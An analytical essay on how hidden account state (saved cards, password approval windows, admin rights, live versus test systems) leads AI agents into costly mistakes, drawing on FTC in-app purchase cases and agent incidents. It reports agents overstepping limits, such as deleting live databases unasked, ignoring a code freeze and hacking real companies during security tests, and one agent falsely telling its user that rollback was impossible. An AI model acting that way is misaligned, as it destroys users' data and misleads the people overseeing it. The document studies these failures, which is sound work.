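A provider can charge a stored card without anyone placing an order. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, August 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, looked at a usage dashboard during dinner and discovered that a weekend coding session with AI had cost $1,000. The provider had automatically charged a card set to auto-renew in steps of $1,000. Jenkins's agent was writing code, not shopping, but the account, like a one-click shop, had a stored card and a setting that allows charges without a review.

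Direct Message News reports a smaller case in which Instinct booked a restaurant table for a man in Los Angeles without his authorisation, and he ended up with a $200 fee. The evidence is weak because it comes from a post by the customer, and the article calls the charge a no-show fee in one place and a cancellation fee in another. Such a charge is plausible, though, because a free booking can still lead to a fee later if it is linked to a card.

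Shops have also begun to offer purchases that need no click. KSL reporters tested an Amazon tool that watches a product's price and buys the product when the price falls far enough (*Your AI can shop for you*, 2026). The customer chooses the product and the price in advance, which is much more specific consent than saving a card for general use.

Customers can't rely on a refund for a mistaken order. KSL reports that banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING have warned that customers may have to pay if an assistant they authorised misunderstood an instruction. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026), American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases in November. Courtney Robinson of the finance company Akoya says in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) that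 there are no standards for who is liable when an agent buys something the user didn't intend.

It is hard to say how many people face this risk. At the same event in June, the technology researcher Matt Maher said that customers still couldn't easily get an agent to complete a purchase, because of security measures, missing standards and shops that block agents. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet sells AI agents, told CBS News that shopping is not yet a good use for them. But by November agents were paying with cards from at least three large American banks, so the obstacles Maher described don't stop everyone.

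### A free trial that asks for no card

A purchase is harder to recognize when it starts as a free trial. Suppose a user wants a market report, and the website offers it with a 30-day free trial of a service that then costs $15 a month until the user cancels. If the account has no stored card, clicking "Start free trial" opens a card form, which is the plainest sign that the trial will turn into a subscription. With a stored card, the same button skips the form and starts the trial immediately.

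An agent could easily misread a trial signup that shows no card form. The company may have no way to charge the user, since some trials simply end after 30 days, or it may already have a saved card to charge.

With some invented figures one can work out how much the missing form should reassure the agent. Suppose 80% of trials renew at full price and half of all accounts have a stored card, with no connection between the two. Trials that simply end never show a form, and they make up 0.2 of all cases. Trials that renew skip the form only if there is a stored card, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So:

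P(trial renews, given no card form) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

The missing payment form on the trial page lowers the chance of a later charge only from 80% to 67%. If the agent knew that the account had no saved card, the chance would fall to zero. If it knew that the account had one, the chance would stay at 80% despite the missing form. The agent can therefore learn more from the account's billing page than from the missing form.

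The saved card is hidden state even when the page clearly shows "then $15 a month" next to the button. Reading that text would help the agent, but the text is the same in both accounts, and the company can collect without asking anyone only in the account with a saved card.

The example does show that the outcome of a click includes its later effects. On the first day the user has lost nothing, and a screenshot would show a successful task. The first charge comes a month later without any further action, perhaps long after the agent's session has ended. If the user notices only after four monthly charges, they have paid $60 for the free report.

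When Instacart offered a membership during the egg purchase, Fowler's agent declined it, although the account's saved card could have paid for it. An agent that starts a trial can still prevent most of the loss by telling the user when the first payment is due, so that the user can cancel in time.

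## When one password entry authorises later purchases

A saved card stays in an account until somebody removes it, but some account state lasts only minutes. After a customer enters a password, a shop may accept further purchases for a while without asking for it again. During this approval window, the buy button looks the same, but clicking it spends money instead of opening a password prompt.

The best evidence on approval windows comes from purchases that children made inside games on their parents' accounts. Between 2014 and 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, pursued Apple, Google and Amazon over these purchases. The children had used their parents' authority to pay, often without either the parents or the children realising it.

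### Apple and Google

A game in Apple's App Store could be free to download and still sell coins or other virtual items during play, for 99 cents to $99.99 each. Before March 2011, when a parent typed a password to install a game, purchases needed no password for the next 15 minutes, so a child who got the device straight afterwards could buy things without any prompt. Apple then began asking for the password at the first purchase inside the game. Entering it still allowed further purchases without a password for 15 minutes, which the prompt didn't mention.

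A child would hand the device to a parent, who would type the password, and the child could then spend without limit for 15 minutes. According to the FTC, Apple often didn't explain that typing the password would complete a purchase. One customer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints, and in January 2014 it agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

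The settlement let Apple keep the window in which one password entry authorises later purchases. Under the terms in *Apple Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (Federal Register, 2014), Apple had to get consent through a deliberate act, such as typing a password. The act had to occur close in time to both the purchase and a clear notice about the charge. Apple had to show the notice at least once on each device and let customers withdraw consent to future charges.

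When Google introduced in-app purchases in 2011, it required no password, so children could run up charges by tapping pop-up boxes. In mid to late 2012 it added a password prompt. The prompt gave no information about the charge, and entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes without another prompt. Google made this 30-minute window optional in March 2014, as Digital Trends reported. That September it settled with the FTC (2014) and agreed to refund at least $19 million.

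### Amazon's changing rules

Amazon changed its rules several times between 2011 and 2014:

| From | When a purchase inside a game needed a password |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | Only if the parent had turned on parental controls |
| March 2012 | Also if a single purchase cost more than $20 |
| February 2013 | Also for a second purchase within five minutes of the first, but often not for an hour after a password entry |
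| May 2013 | Also for the first purchase on a Kindle Fire, Amazon's tablet |
| June 2014 | At the first purchase on newer devices, Amazon asked whether to require a password for later ones |

Published accounts seem to disagree about these dates, mainly because each leaves something out. Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids' In-App Purchases* (2016) describes the February 2013 rules and reports that a password requirement for first purchases followed within months. Fitzpatrick's *Amazon Found Liable For Billing Parents For Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges* (2016) omits the February rules and dates the password requirement for first purchases to May.

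The FTC's draft complaint described a window of 15 minutes to an hour in which one password entry authorised later purchases. That range is consistent with both the 15 minutes in the FTC's summary of its complaint and the hour in Kelley Drye's account.

Suppose that in March 2013 a child taps to buy $19.99 worth of coins, with parental controls off. The first tap goes through without a password. A second tap brings up a password prompt if it comes three minutes later, but not if it comes six minutes later. If a parent enters the password, there may be no more prompts for an hour. To predict whether a tap would bring up a prompt, the child would need to know the price, the time since the last purchase, the time since the last password entry and the parental control setting.

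Under these rules, a child who made a purchase every six minutes could make ten in an hour, for $199.90, without seeing a prompt. In some games, a prompt would have appeared sooner. According to Amazon's account, summarised in Arent Fox's *Amazon Fights Injunction in FTC Action Over In-App Billing Practices*, the company also asked for passwords in "high-risk" apps, those that drew the most complaints. Amazon said its refinements had dramatically reduced complaints.

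Amazon initially showed a pop-up with the amount of the charge, according to the law firm Mintz (2014). Once somebody had clicked "get item" or something similar, Amazon stored that response and skipped the pop-up on later purchases, so the price could disappear from the screen. The only person to see the pop-up on a parent's device may have been a child who couldn't read it.

### The court's unfairness test

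Apple and Google settled, but Amazon went to court and lost. In April 2016 Judge John Coughenour found it liable for an unfair practice. The FTC's commentary on the ruling sets out the test, under which a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

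Amazon argued that it gave refunds freely, so its customers weren't injured. The judge replied that this argument left out customers who hadn't complained. Many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, and those who did know lost time getting their money back. Amazon's stated policy was also that these purchases were final. Carrier Management (2016) reports that the judge found 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them.

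Amazon's other main argument was that leaving out the password benefited customers, who prefer a smooth purchase. Coughenour replied that a shop can offer a smooth purchase and still ask for consent, and that a clear notice and request for permission at the start might even be smoother than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable password prompt formulas".

Parents could have turned on parental controls, but the judge found that most customers didn't know about in-app purchases when Amazon introduced them, and the games carried the label "FREE". According to Fitzpatrick, until June 2013 the only warning during a download was near the bottom of a long description, in the same type as the surrounding text.

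Amazon's liability is more certain than the size of the loss. The FTC wanted $26.5 million, which Judge Coughenour called "too high", partly because the estimate might have included failed password attempts unrelated to children, as Fortune (2016) reported. He told Amazon to notify customers and let them claim refunds. Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017, and the FTC (2017) then announced that more than $70 million in charges might be eligible for refunds. Amazon may have paid out much less than that.

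The eligible charges ran until May 2016, although the judge found that Amazon had been informing customers clearly since June 2014. The gap is probably due to first-generation Kindle Fire tablets, which no longer received software updates and still allowed purchases of $1 or less without a password. Two customers with the same account settings could therefore face different password rules if one had an older device.

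### Wright's dissent

Commissioner Joshua Wright, an economist, voted against the Apple settlement. He pointed out that even 200,000 complaints would be only four per million app downloads. Since March 2011, parents had also needed to enter a password before the window opened, which he argued should have prompted them to ask questions before giving the device back to their child. Apple had explained the window in its terms and conditions since at least June 2011, and parents could turn off in-app purchases. Wright conceded that parents arguably couldn't have avoided the earlier charges, when a password entered to install a game also authorised purchases inside it.

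Wright's central argument was that extra notices cost something to every customer, including the great majority who never have a problem. The dissent estimates how small that cost would have to be:

p × c = (1 − p) × Y

Here p is the share of customers who would benefit from the notice, c is the value of the time it takes to get a refund, and Y is the cost to everyone else at which the notice does as much harm as good. For c, Wright used half an hour of average US pay, $11.95. For p, he took $325 million, ten times Apple's minimum refund, as a deliberately high guess at the unauthorised purchases, and divided it by Apple's device sales to get 0.08%.

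0.0008 × $11.95 = 0.9992 × Y, so Y ≈ $0.01

If the notice cost other customers more than about a penny per transaction, it would do more harm than good.

The break-even cost of a penny depends heavily on using device sales, which include the price of every iPhone. Wright also reports that the same $325 million was about 4.6% of App Store sales. Using that percentage instead raises the break-even cost to about 58 cents, though replacing $325 million with the actual settlement figure of $32.5 million would lower it to about 6 cents. Wright also assumed that affected customers would notice the charge and get their money back, but a parent who never noticed a $20 charge lost the $20, as the judge in the Amazon case recognised.

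The majority's reply also weakens the calculation. Ramirez and Brill (2014) wrote in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* that they objected to Apple hiding the window, not to the window itself, and that a few words on the existing prompt would have been enough. Since the settlement required the notice only once per device, its cost would be spread over many transactions. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen added that the FTC should weigh the harm against the benefits of leaving out the notice, not against the overall benefits of Apple's products.

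But Wright was correct that the FTC hadn't studied how customers would react to different notices. In a speech that July, *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection*, Wright (2014) said that warning customers about a hidden defect can only help, whereas an on-screen notice changes what a product is like to use. Critics of the Amazon ruling had similar worries. In *Court Decision Gives FTC Sweeping Discretion to Second-Guess Web Design*, Berin Szóka, president of the policy group TechFreedom, predicted a web that was "a lot less user-friendly and a lot more ugly". The court, however, had refused to issue an injunction, so it didn't require Amazon to adopt any particular design.

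The majority has the better argument about a one-time notice. Wright's objections would be much stronger against a prompt before every purchase, which the FTC didn't demand.

### How an agent resembles the child

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer ink and then find some paper, from a shop where entering a password authorises purchases for the next 15 minutes. When the agent checks out with the ink, the shop asks for the password, and the user takes over, types it and leaves. The agent then finds some paper and presses "Buy now", expecting another password prompt where the user can check the price. Because the 15 minutes haven't passed, the shop charges the card without another prompt.

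The agent has made a mode error. Like the child, it couldn't see that the window was open, and the user, like the parent, thought the password covered one purchase. The agent had just seen a password prompt, which made it more likely to expect another, but entering that password had turned the prompts off.

An agent that clicks once every ten seconds (an invented rate) can also make 90 clicks in 15 minutes. If a confirmation page loads slowly and the agent presses the button again, the shop may accept a duplicate order that a password prompt would have stopped.

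The problem extends beyond games. Wright observed that many banking and retail sites let customers make a series of transactions after one password entry, until some time has passed or the session expires. He meant this as a defence of Apple, since nobody thinks such sites are unfair. But an agent using one of these sites could also make further transactions during that period without anyone re-entering the password.

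### Where the comparison fails

An operator can configure an agent to ask the user before every purchase, even when the shop doesn't require a password. A parent can give a small child the same instruction but can be less confident that the child will follow it.

An agent can also read the terms and conditions, which few parents do, so Wright's point about Apple's terms is more persuasive for agents than it was for families. But the terms only cover how long a window lasts. The agent also needs to know when somebody last entered the password, and it may have no record of an entry made before its task began. If somebody enters the password during the task, the agent can track the time since then.

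The parents in these cases had given their children a game to play and hadn't asked them to buy anything. Someone who sends an agent shopping has authorised at least some purchases, so it is harder to say which ones went beyond the request. The paper in the example might be exactly what the user wanted. The in-app cases therefore don't settle who should pay for an agent's mistaken order. The sums involved also don't predict what agents will cost their users, because many of the games encouraged children to buy things and an agent has no desire for in-game items.

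The FTC's remedy, a notice on the password prompt, also works less well when the shopper is an agent. Whoever types the password sees the notice. A parent who read it could keep the tablet from the child for 15 minutes, and a user could likewise keep the agent out of the shop. But a user who expects the agent to stop at the next checkout may not think to tell the agent about the notice. If the agent enters the password itself, it may see the notice and the user may never learn of it.

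## Administrator rights and live rather than test systems

Saved cards and approval windows affect whether a click spends money. In work accounts, a click can also destroy records, and how bad that is depends on whether the account has administrator rights and whether the system is live or a test system.

How much an agent's action can affect depends on the account's role. An ordinary member of a workspace can usually delete their own records, while an administrator can delete everyone's. It also matters whether the agent is working in a live system, which holds real records, or a test or staging system, which holds made-up or copied ones.

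Suppose a company keeps its customer list in a web application. Each salesperson sees only their own customers, and an administrator sees all of them. An agent ticks "Select all" and presses "Delete":

| Signed in as | Test system | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | A few made-up customers disappear | The member's own customers disappear |
| Administrator | All the made-up customers disappear, and somebody has to reload them | All the company's customers disappear |

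An agent may know that a system is live but not that the account belongs to an administrator, or the reverse. The only visible sign of administrator rights could be a longer list.

An agent with a wider role needs to be more certain whether a system is live or a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a member can delete 10 customer records, an administrator can delete 10,000, and each real record costs $2 to replace. Deleting everything on the live system would cost $20 from the member's account and $20,000 from the administrator's. If there is a 1% chance that the system is live, the expected loss is 20 cents for the member and $200 for the administrator. That chance would have to fall to 1 in 1,000 to reduce the administrator's expected loss to $20, the amount a member would lose on a system known to be live.

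An agent with broad permissions can do harm even when nobody mistakes a live system for a test one. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a user who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent wrote and ran code that moved nearly the whole balance of that currency, worth about $1,446, from one of the user's wallets to another. It was working in the correct live account, but it had access to far more than the one position.

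Agents often get their permissions from the person who runs them. The security company Adversa AI reports a case where a coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed a two-person approval requirement.

### GitLab's wrong server

People made mistakes of this kind long before agents did. GitLab, which hosts software projects, ran its website on a primary database server, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, which handled all the traffic. A secondary server, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, kept a copy and was ready to take over.

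On the evening of January 31, 2017, GitLab's site came under heavy load and data stopped copying from the primary database server to the secondary. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the repair. An engineer had to empty the database directory on the secondary server and copy everything from the primary again. The engineer emptied the directory, but the copying program then hung without a useful message. A colleague who wasn't there that evening later explained that this was normal.

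At about 11:30 p.m. UTC, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind and deleted the directory again. This time the engineer ran the command on the primary server, noticed the mistake after a second or two, and stopped it. By then, the command had deleted about 300 GB of data.

This was a mode error, because the command was right for one server but disastrous on the other. Both servers belonged to the live system, but in practice they differed as a test system differs from a live one: the engineer could safely delete the data on one, while the other held the only current copy.

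GitLab decided to make the prompt, the text that appears before each typed command, show the server and environment more clearly, rather than stop engineers from running certain commands. That choice suggests the server names already distinguished the machines, but the single-digit difference between them was too easy to miss.

The backups failed as well. The daily backup program had been stopping with an error because its version was too old for the database. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them. GitLab recovered only because an engineer had copied the live database into the staging environment about six hours earlier, to test a way of reducing the load. Copying it back took around 18 hours. The site lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

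A test system can hold data worth keeping. If somebody had deleted the staging copy that evening, GitLab would have had to fall back on one that was almost 24 hours old. A test system can also affect the outside world. GitLab removes the webhooks whenever it makes a staging copy, because otherwise a test could accidentally send messages to other services.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task in its staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what it did:

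1. It ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway one command with the token, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database.

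The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote that it also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment system went on billing PocketOS's newest customers, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

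The deletion took place on Friday, April 24, though reports conflict on the date. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reproduces a post dated April 25, in which Crane wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday, and the same report puts April 23 one day before the deletion.

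#### A token with more power than its owner knew

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Crane says every Railway token had this power. Railway disputes that in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that this one gave access to everything in the account, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, Railway's server treated anyone holding the token as an administrator, though Crane thought of it as a minor credential.

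The loss happened only because the token had wide access and the agent was mistaken about what the command would reach. The live database would have survived the agent's wrong guess if the token had been confined to staging. If the agent had established that the volume was live, it would probably have left it alone, even with the wide token.

Abdelwahab argues that the accident happened partly because an agent, unlike a person, often doesn't know that "production" and "staging" mean different things, or misunderstands the difference. But someone who knows the difference can still be wrong about which system the next command will reach. GitLab's engineer surely understood the difference between a primary and a secondary server, and deleted the wrong one anyway.

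#### The same deletion by another route

Railway's customers can also delete a volume from its dashboard. A deletion there took effect only after 48 hours. The agent sent its command through Railway's API, the interface for programs, where deletion was immediate. If a browser agent had made the same mistake in the dashboard, the owner would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Railway had known about this difference. A customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support site, after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API documentation described the command as permanent. Users who knew only the dashboard could therefore wrongly assume that API deletions were reversible too.

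#### Recovery

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Early reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, end with PocketOS running on its three-month-old backup.

Railway recovered the database, and according to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all its data back. He says the API command had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data, a claim that seems to come from the earlier reports.

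On May 1, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. It had begun to delay backup deletions too, and it promised to review how it presents tokens. The 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it would help less with a volume that nobody checks for a week.

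### What the agent's "confession" can show

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed rules it had broken. Crane published the reply as a written confession, and many news reports repeated it.

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised treating the details with caution, since some came from the chatbot itself. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes new text based on the conversation so far. By then the conversation contained the command, the rules and an angry question from Crane, which was enough for the model to write a plausible confession whatever had actually led to the command.

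Parts of the reply don't fit the facts well. The agent confessed to breaking a rule it quoted against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but that rule doesn't mention databases and didn't literally cover what the agent had done. The agent also wrote about deleting "a staging volume", whereas Railway describes a production volume. The agent may have picked the wrong volume, or staging and production may have shared one. The reply doesn't make clear which happened, and the two mistakes call for different precautions.

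The command itself is much better evidence than the agent's later explanation. Crane and Railway both published it, and it shows which action the agent took and that the request specified a volume by its ID but didn't specify an environment. Any text the agent produced while working, before anyone knew of the damage, would also be more useful than the later explanation, though it might not reveal everything that influenced the choice.

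### A live database in place of a disposable one

On July 28, 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases and records each change to that structure in a file called a migration. To work out what structure a set of migrations should produce, Prisma replays them in a disposable "shadow database". Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, and then somebody has to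 supply the address of a database to use.

The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migrations. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that the site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, along with its users, reviews and ratings. Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

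The command contained the live database's address, a visible cue that the live system was involved. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both databases, but the tool didn't enforce the warning. The command's name, "migrate diff", was misleading because programmers normally expect a "diff" to compare two things and leave both unchanged.

Prisma already had a safeguard against agents when the July loss occurred. It had announced in August 2025 that its software would recognise popular coding agents and require explicit confirmation before they ran destructive commands such as "migrate reset" (Prisma, 2025), but the loss came through a different command. An operator's list of dangerous buttons can likewise omit one that causes damage.

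According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live environment with a test one. The command is consistent with that, but the agent may instead have correctly identified the database as live and failed to predict that Prisma would wipe it. In that case, checking which database it was connected to wouldn't have helped.

Madden, writing on Prisma's blog, argues that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. The post promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no reset command, so the company benefits from this view. The case supports part of the argument, because a simple check that compared two addresses could have stopped the wipe. But the developer had also given the agent full access to the live database, and a different tool would also have had ways to destroy the data.

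Madden mentions another case in which a user asked for a change to a single field and lost 87 tables. A settings file pointed at the live database, and the tool didn't check it. The agent could have run the same command safely if the file had pointed at a test database.

### Replit in 2025

An earlier case shows that a supposed test environment can fail to be separate from the live system. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin complained publicly on July 18, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized on July 20 (SFist, 2025).

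Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had these warnings and violated the freeze anyway.

Lemkin's team assumed that the preview version of the app had its own database, but at that time Replit used a single database for testing and for live customers. Anyone who checked would have found the agent working in the development version and wrongly concluded that live data was not at risk. Reading labels more carefully couldn't have prevented this mistake, because there was no separate test database to label.

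Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze, since the agent could still change code whenever somebody used the ordinary mode.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. That was false, and Lemkin got the data back. He told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage and discovered it was wrong. The agent also said it had panicked when it saw empty query results. Many reports repeated this explanation, which deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession.

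### How often this happens

Halamish and Tokarev of the security company Cyera made the largest count. They collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted the records, and the research team reviewed the results by hand. The team verified 344 cases relevant to companies in which an agent caused damage. No outside attacker played a part in 188 of these. In 65 cases an agent deleted something, such as a database, files or cloud resources.

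The numbers are rough. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, and the report doesn't explain how that fits with 188. Some incidents may appear in more than one category. Cyera also sells protection against such damage, so it benefits if companies worry about it.

The count rose sharply from December 2025, after only 27 cases between January and November of that year. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if agents had become more careful. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these figures without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Companies also don't disclose some accidents.

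Adversa AI compiled a much shorter list of nine publicly documented cases in fourteen months where a coding agent destroyed data. It found that the agent was usually carrying out a sensible task, such as clearing out temporary files. Often the damage came from a technical error in how the computer interpreted the command. For example, a misplaced quotation mark can make a deletion cover the wrong folder.

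Neither count gives the number of deletions that happened because an agent was wrong about its role or environment, so the 65 deletions don't measure how common that mistake is. They do show that agents also deleted data belonging to organisations other than PocketOS and SaaStr.

### Real systems in a supposed simulation

Before the deletions at PocketOS and on the developer's website, nobody had told the agent that the live database was a test database. In some of Anthropic's own safety tests, however, the instructions described everything the model could reach as a test system.

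Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model broke into systems belonging to three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran the exercises with Irregular, a testing company.

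According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. When Claude came across real systems there, it "treated them as part of the exercise". Freestone (2026), in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, summarises Irregular's account of how a naming error led a model to a company unconnected to the test. The model exploited real weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a live database.

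The evidence that the model held a false belief is stronger here than in the PocketOS case, because the misleading instructions existed before it acted. Anthropic's account of how Claude understood them is still an interpretation, and the company has an interest in an explanation that blames the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a deeper analysis and plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

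Anthropic found these break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate may understate how often a model would act on a false belief of this kind, since many of the other runs may have given it no real system to find. An agent that books flights has less reason to attack a system than these models did, because the exercises asked them to break into systems and Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

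In another incident from July 2026, agents in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. It is less clear that these agents made the same mistake, because AISI's *Incident Report* gives a mixed picture of how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

An ordinary operator could cause a milder version of the mistake without any hacking. Suppose a shop owner tries an agent on a test shop and writes in its instructions that all orders are simulated. Later, the owner connects the agent to the real shop but forgets to change the instructions. If the agent relies on them, it could refund a hundred real orders to see whether the refund button works.

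## How an agent can find out which state an account is in

An agent might refund real orders because its instructions were written for a different shop and call the orders simulated. It could check this by looking for evidence in the shop itself. Some evidence, such as a name in the corner of a page, is easy to find but weak. A response from the server that will carry out the action is much stronger evidence, but a browser agent often has no way to get one.

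### Kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A name in the corner | A visitor the site doesn't recognise | The site may still show the name after the session has expired, and a name doesn't show what the account can do |
| The wording on a button | Very little | Shops use the same label for different actions |
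| "staging" in the web address | Very little | The site may be connected to the live database |
| A card's last digits on a review page | An account with no card | The page appears only after the first click, and another button may skip it |
| An account settings page | Default cards and one-click settings other than those shown | It may leave out cards in the browser or a wallet |
| A test-mode banner | Real charges in the part of the site that the banner covers | Emails and customer records may still be real |
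| The prefix of a payment key | Real charges made with a test key | It covers only payments |
| The system's answer about who is signed in | Acting as the wrong user | It doesn't list what that user may do |
| A token's list of permissions | Actions the list excludes, if the server enforces it | A broad permission can cover more than its name suggests |
| A dry run | Effects that the preview would have shown | Tools differ in what they simulate |

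The weakest evidence of an account's state is text that can differ from what the server does, such as a web address. A developer can copy a live site to an address containing "staging" and accidentally leave the copy connected to the live database. The strongest evidence comes from the system that will carry out the action.

Payment keys are a more reliable sign than banners of whether payments are real. A key is a string that a shop's software sends with each payment request. Stripe's secret keys begin with "sk_test_" or "sk_live_", and a request with a test key can't charge a real card. A browser agent rarely sees a secret key, which stays on the shop's server, but the page's code often contains a public key that begins with "pk_test_" or "pk_live_". A test key shows only that payments are simulated, and the "Delete customer" button on the same site may still erase real records.

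The last digits of a card number on a review page are good evidence that the account has a saved card, but the agent sees them only after pressing "Buy now". In an account with one-click ordering, pressing the button would already have charged the card. To find out which state the account is in beforehand, the agent has to open the settings page.

An agent that manages servers can often run a command to check which account it is using. On Amazon's cloud platform, for example, one read-only command returns the account number and the user behind the current credentials. The agent at PocketOS guessed that deleting a volume would affect only staging, but it could have tested that guess with a read-only query. Few online shops offer visitors a similar command, so a browser agent usually has to rely on the account page.

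A dry run reports on an action without carrying it out, but the report may cover very little. On Amazon's cloud platform, a dry run of a request to delete a server checks only whether the caller has permission, so an administrator who had picked the wrong server would pass. An agent also can't recognise a harmless preview by its name, since Prisma's "migrate diff" sounded like one but wiped a live database.

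### When no warning appears

Suppose half of the accounts that charge immediately show a notice reading "1-Click is on", and no other accounts do. An agent looks at the page and finds no notice. If 20% of all accounts charge immediately, then 10% of all accounts charge without showing a notice, and the other 80% are harmless. So:

P(immediate charge, given no notice) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The missing notice has lowered the risk from 20% to 11%, which is far from proof of safety.

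The notice may also be somewhere the agent hasn't looked. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that needed a table column named "topics", which was visible only after scrolling sideways. The agent repeatedly concluded that nothing on the page matched, and stopped. An agent that looked for a one-click notice in the same way would conclude that the setting was off.

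Live sites don't have a test-mode banner, so an agent that finds no banner should assume the site is live until it has better evidence.

Weak evidence about an account's state is more useful when it contradicts what the agent expects. For example, if the page shows someone else's account name, the agent has enough reason to stop, although seeing the expected name wouldn't show that a click is safe.

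### When a check is worth its cost

In the earlier example, an agent is looking at "Buy now" for a $60 item that nobody asked for. Suppose it now has a reason to click, because the shop shows its delivery price only at checkout and knowing that price is worth $5 to the user. The chance of an immediate charge is still 0.2. There is a 0.8 chance that the account is a guest account or the click leads to a review page, and in either case the agent gets the price without a charge.

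- Clicking without checking is worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $60 = −$8.
- Not clicking is worth $0.
- Checking first, with a free check that is never wrong, is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, because the agent clicks only in the harmless accounts.
- Checking first with a free check that misses one charging account in ten is worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.02 × $60 = $2.80.

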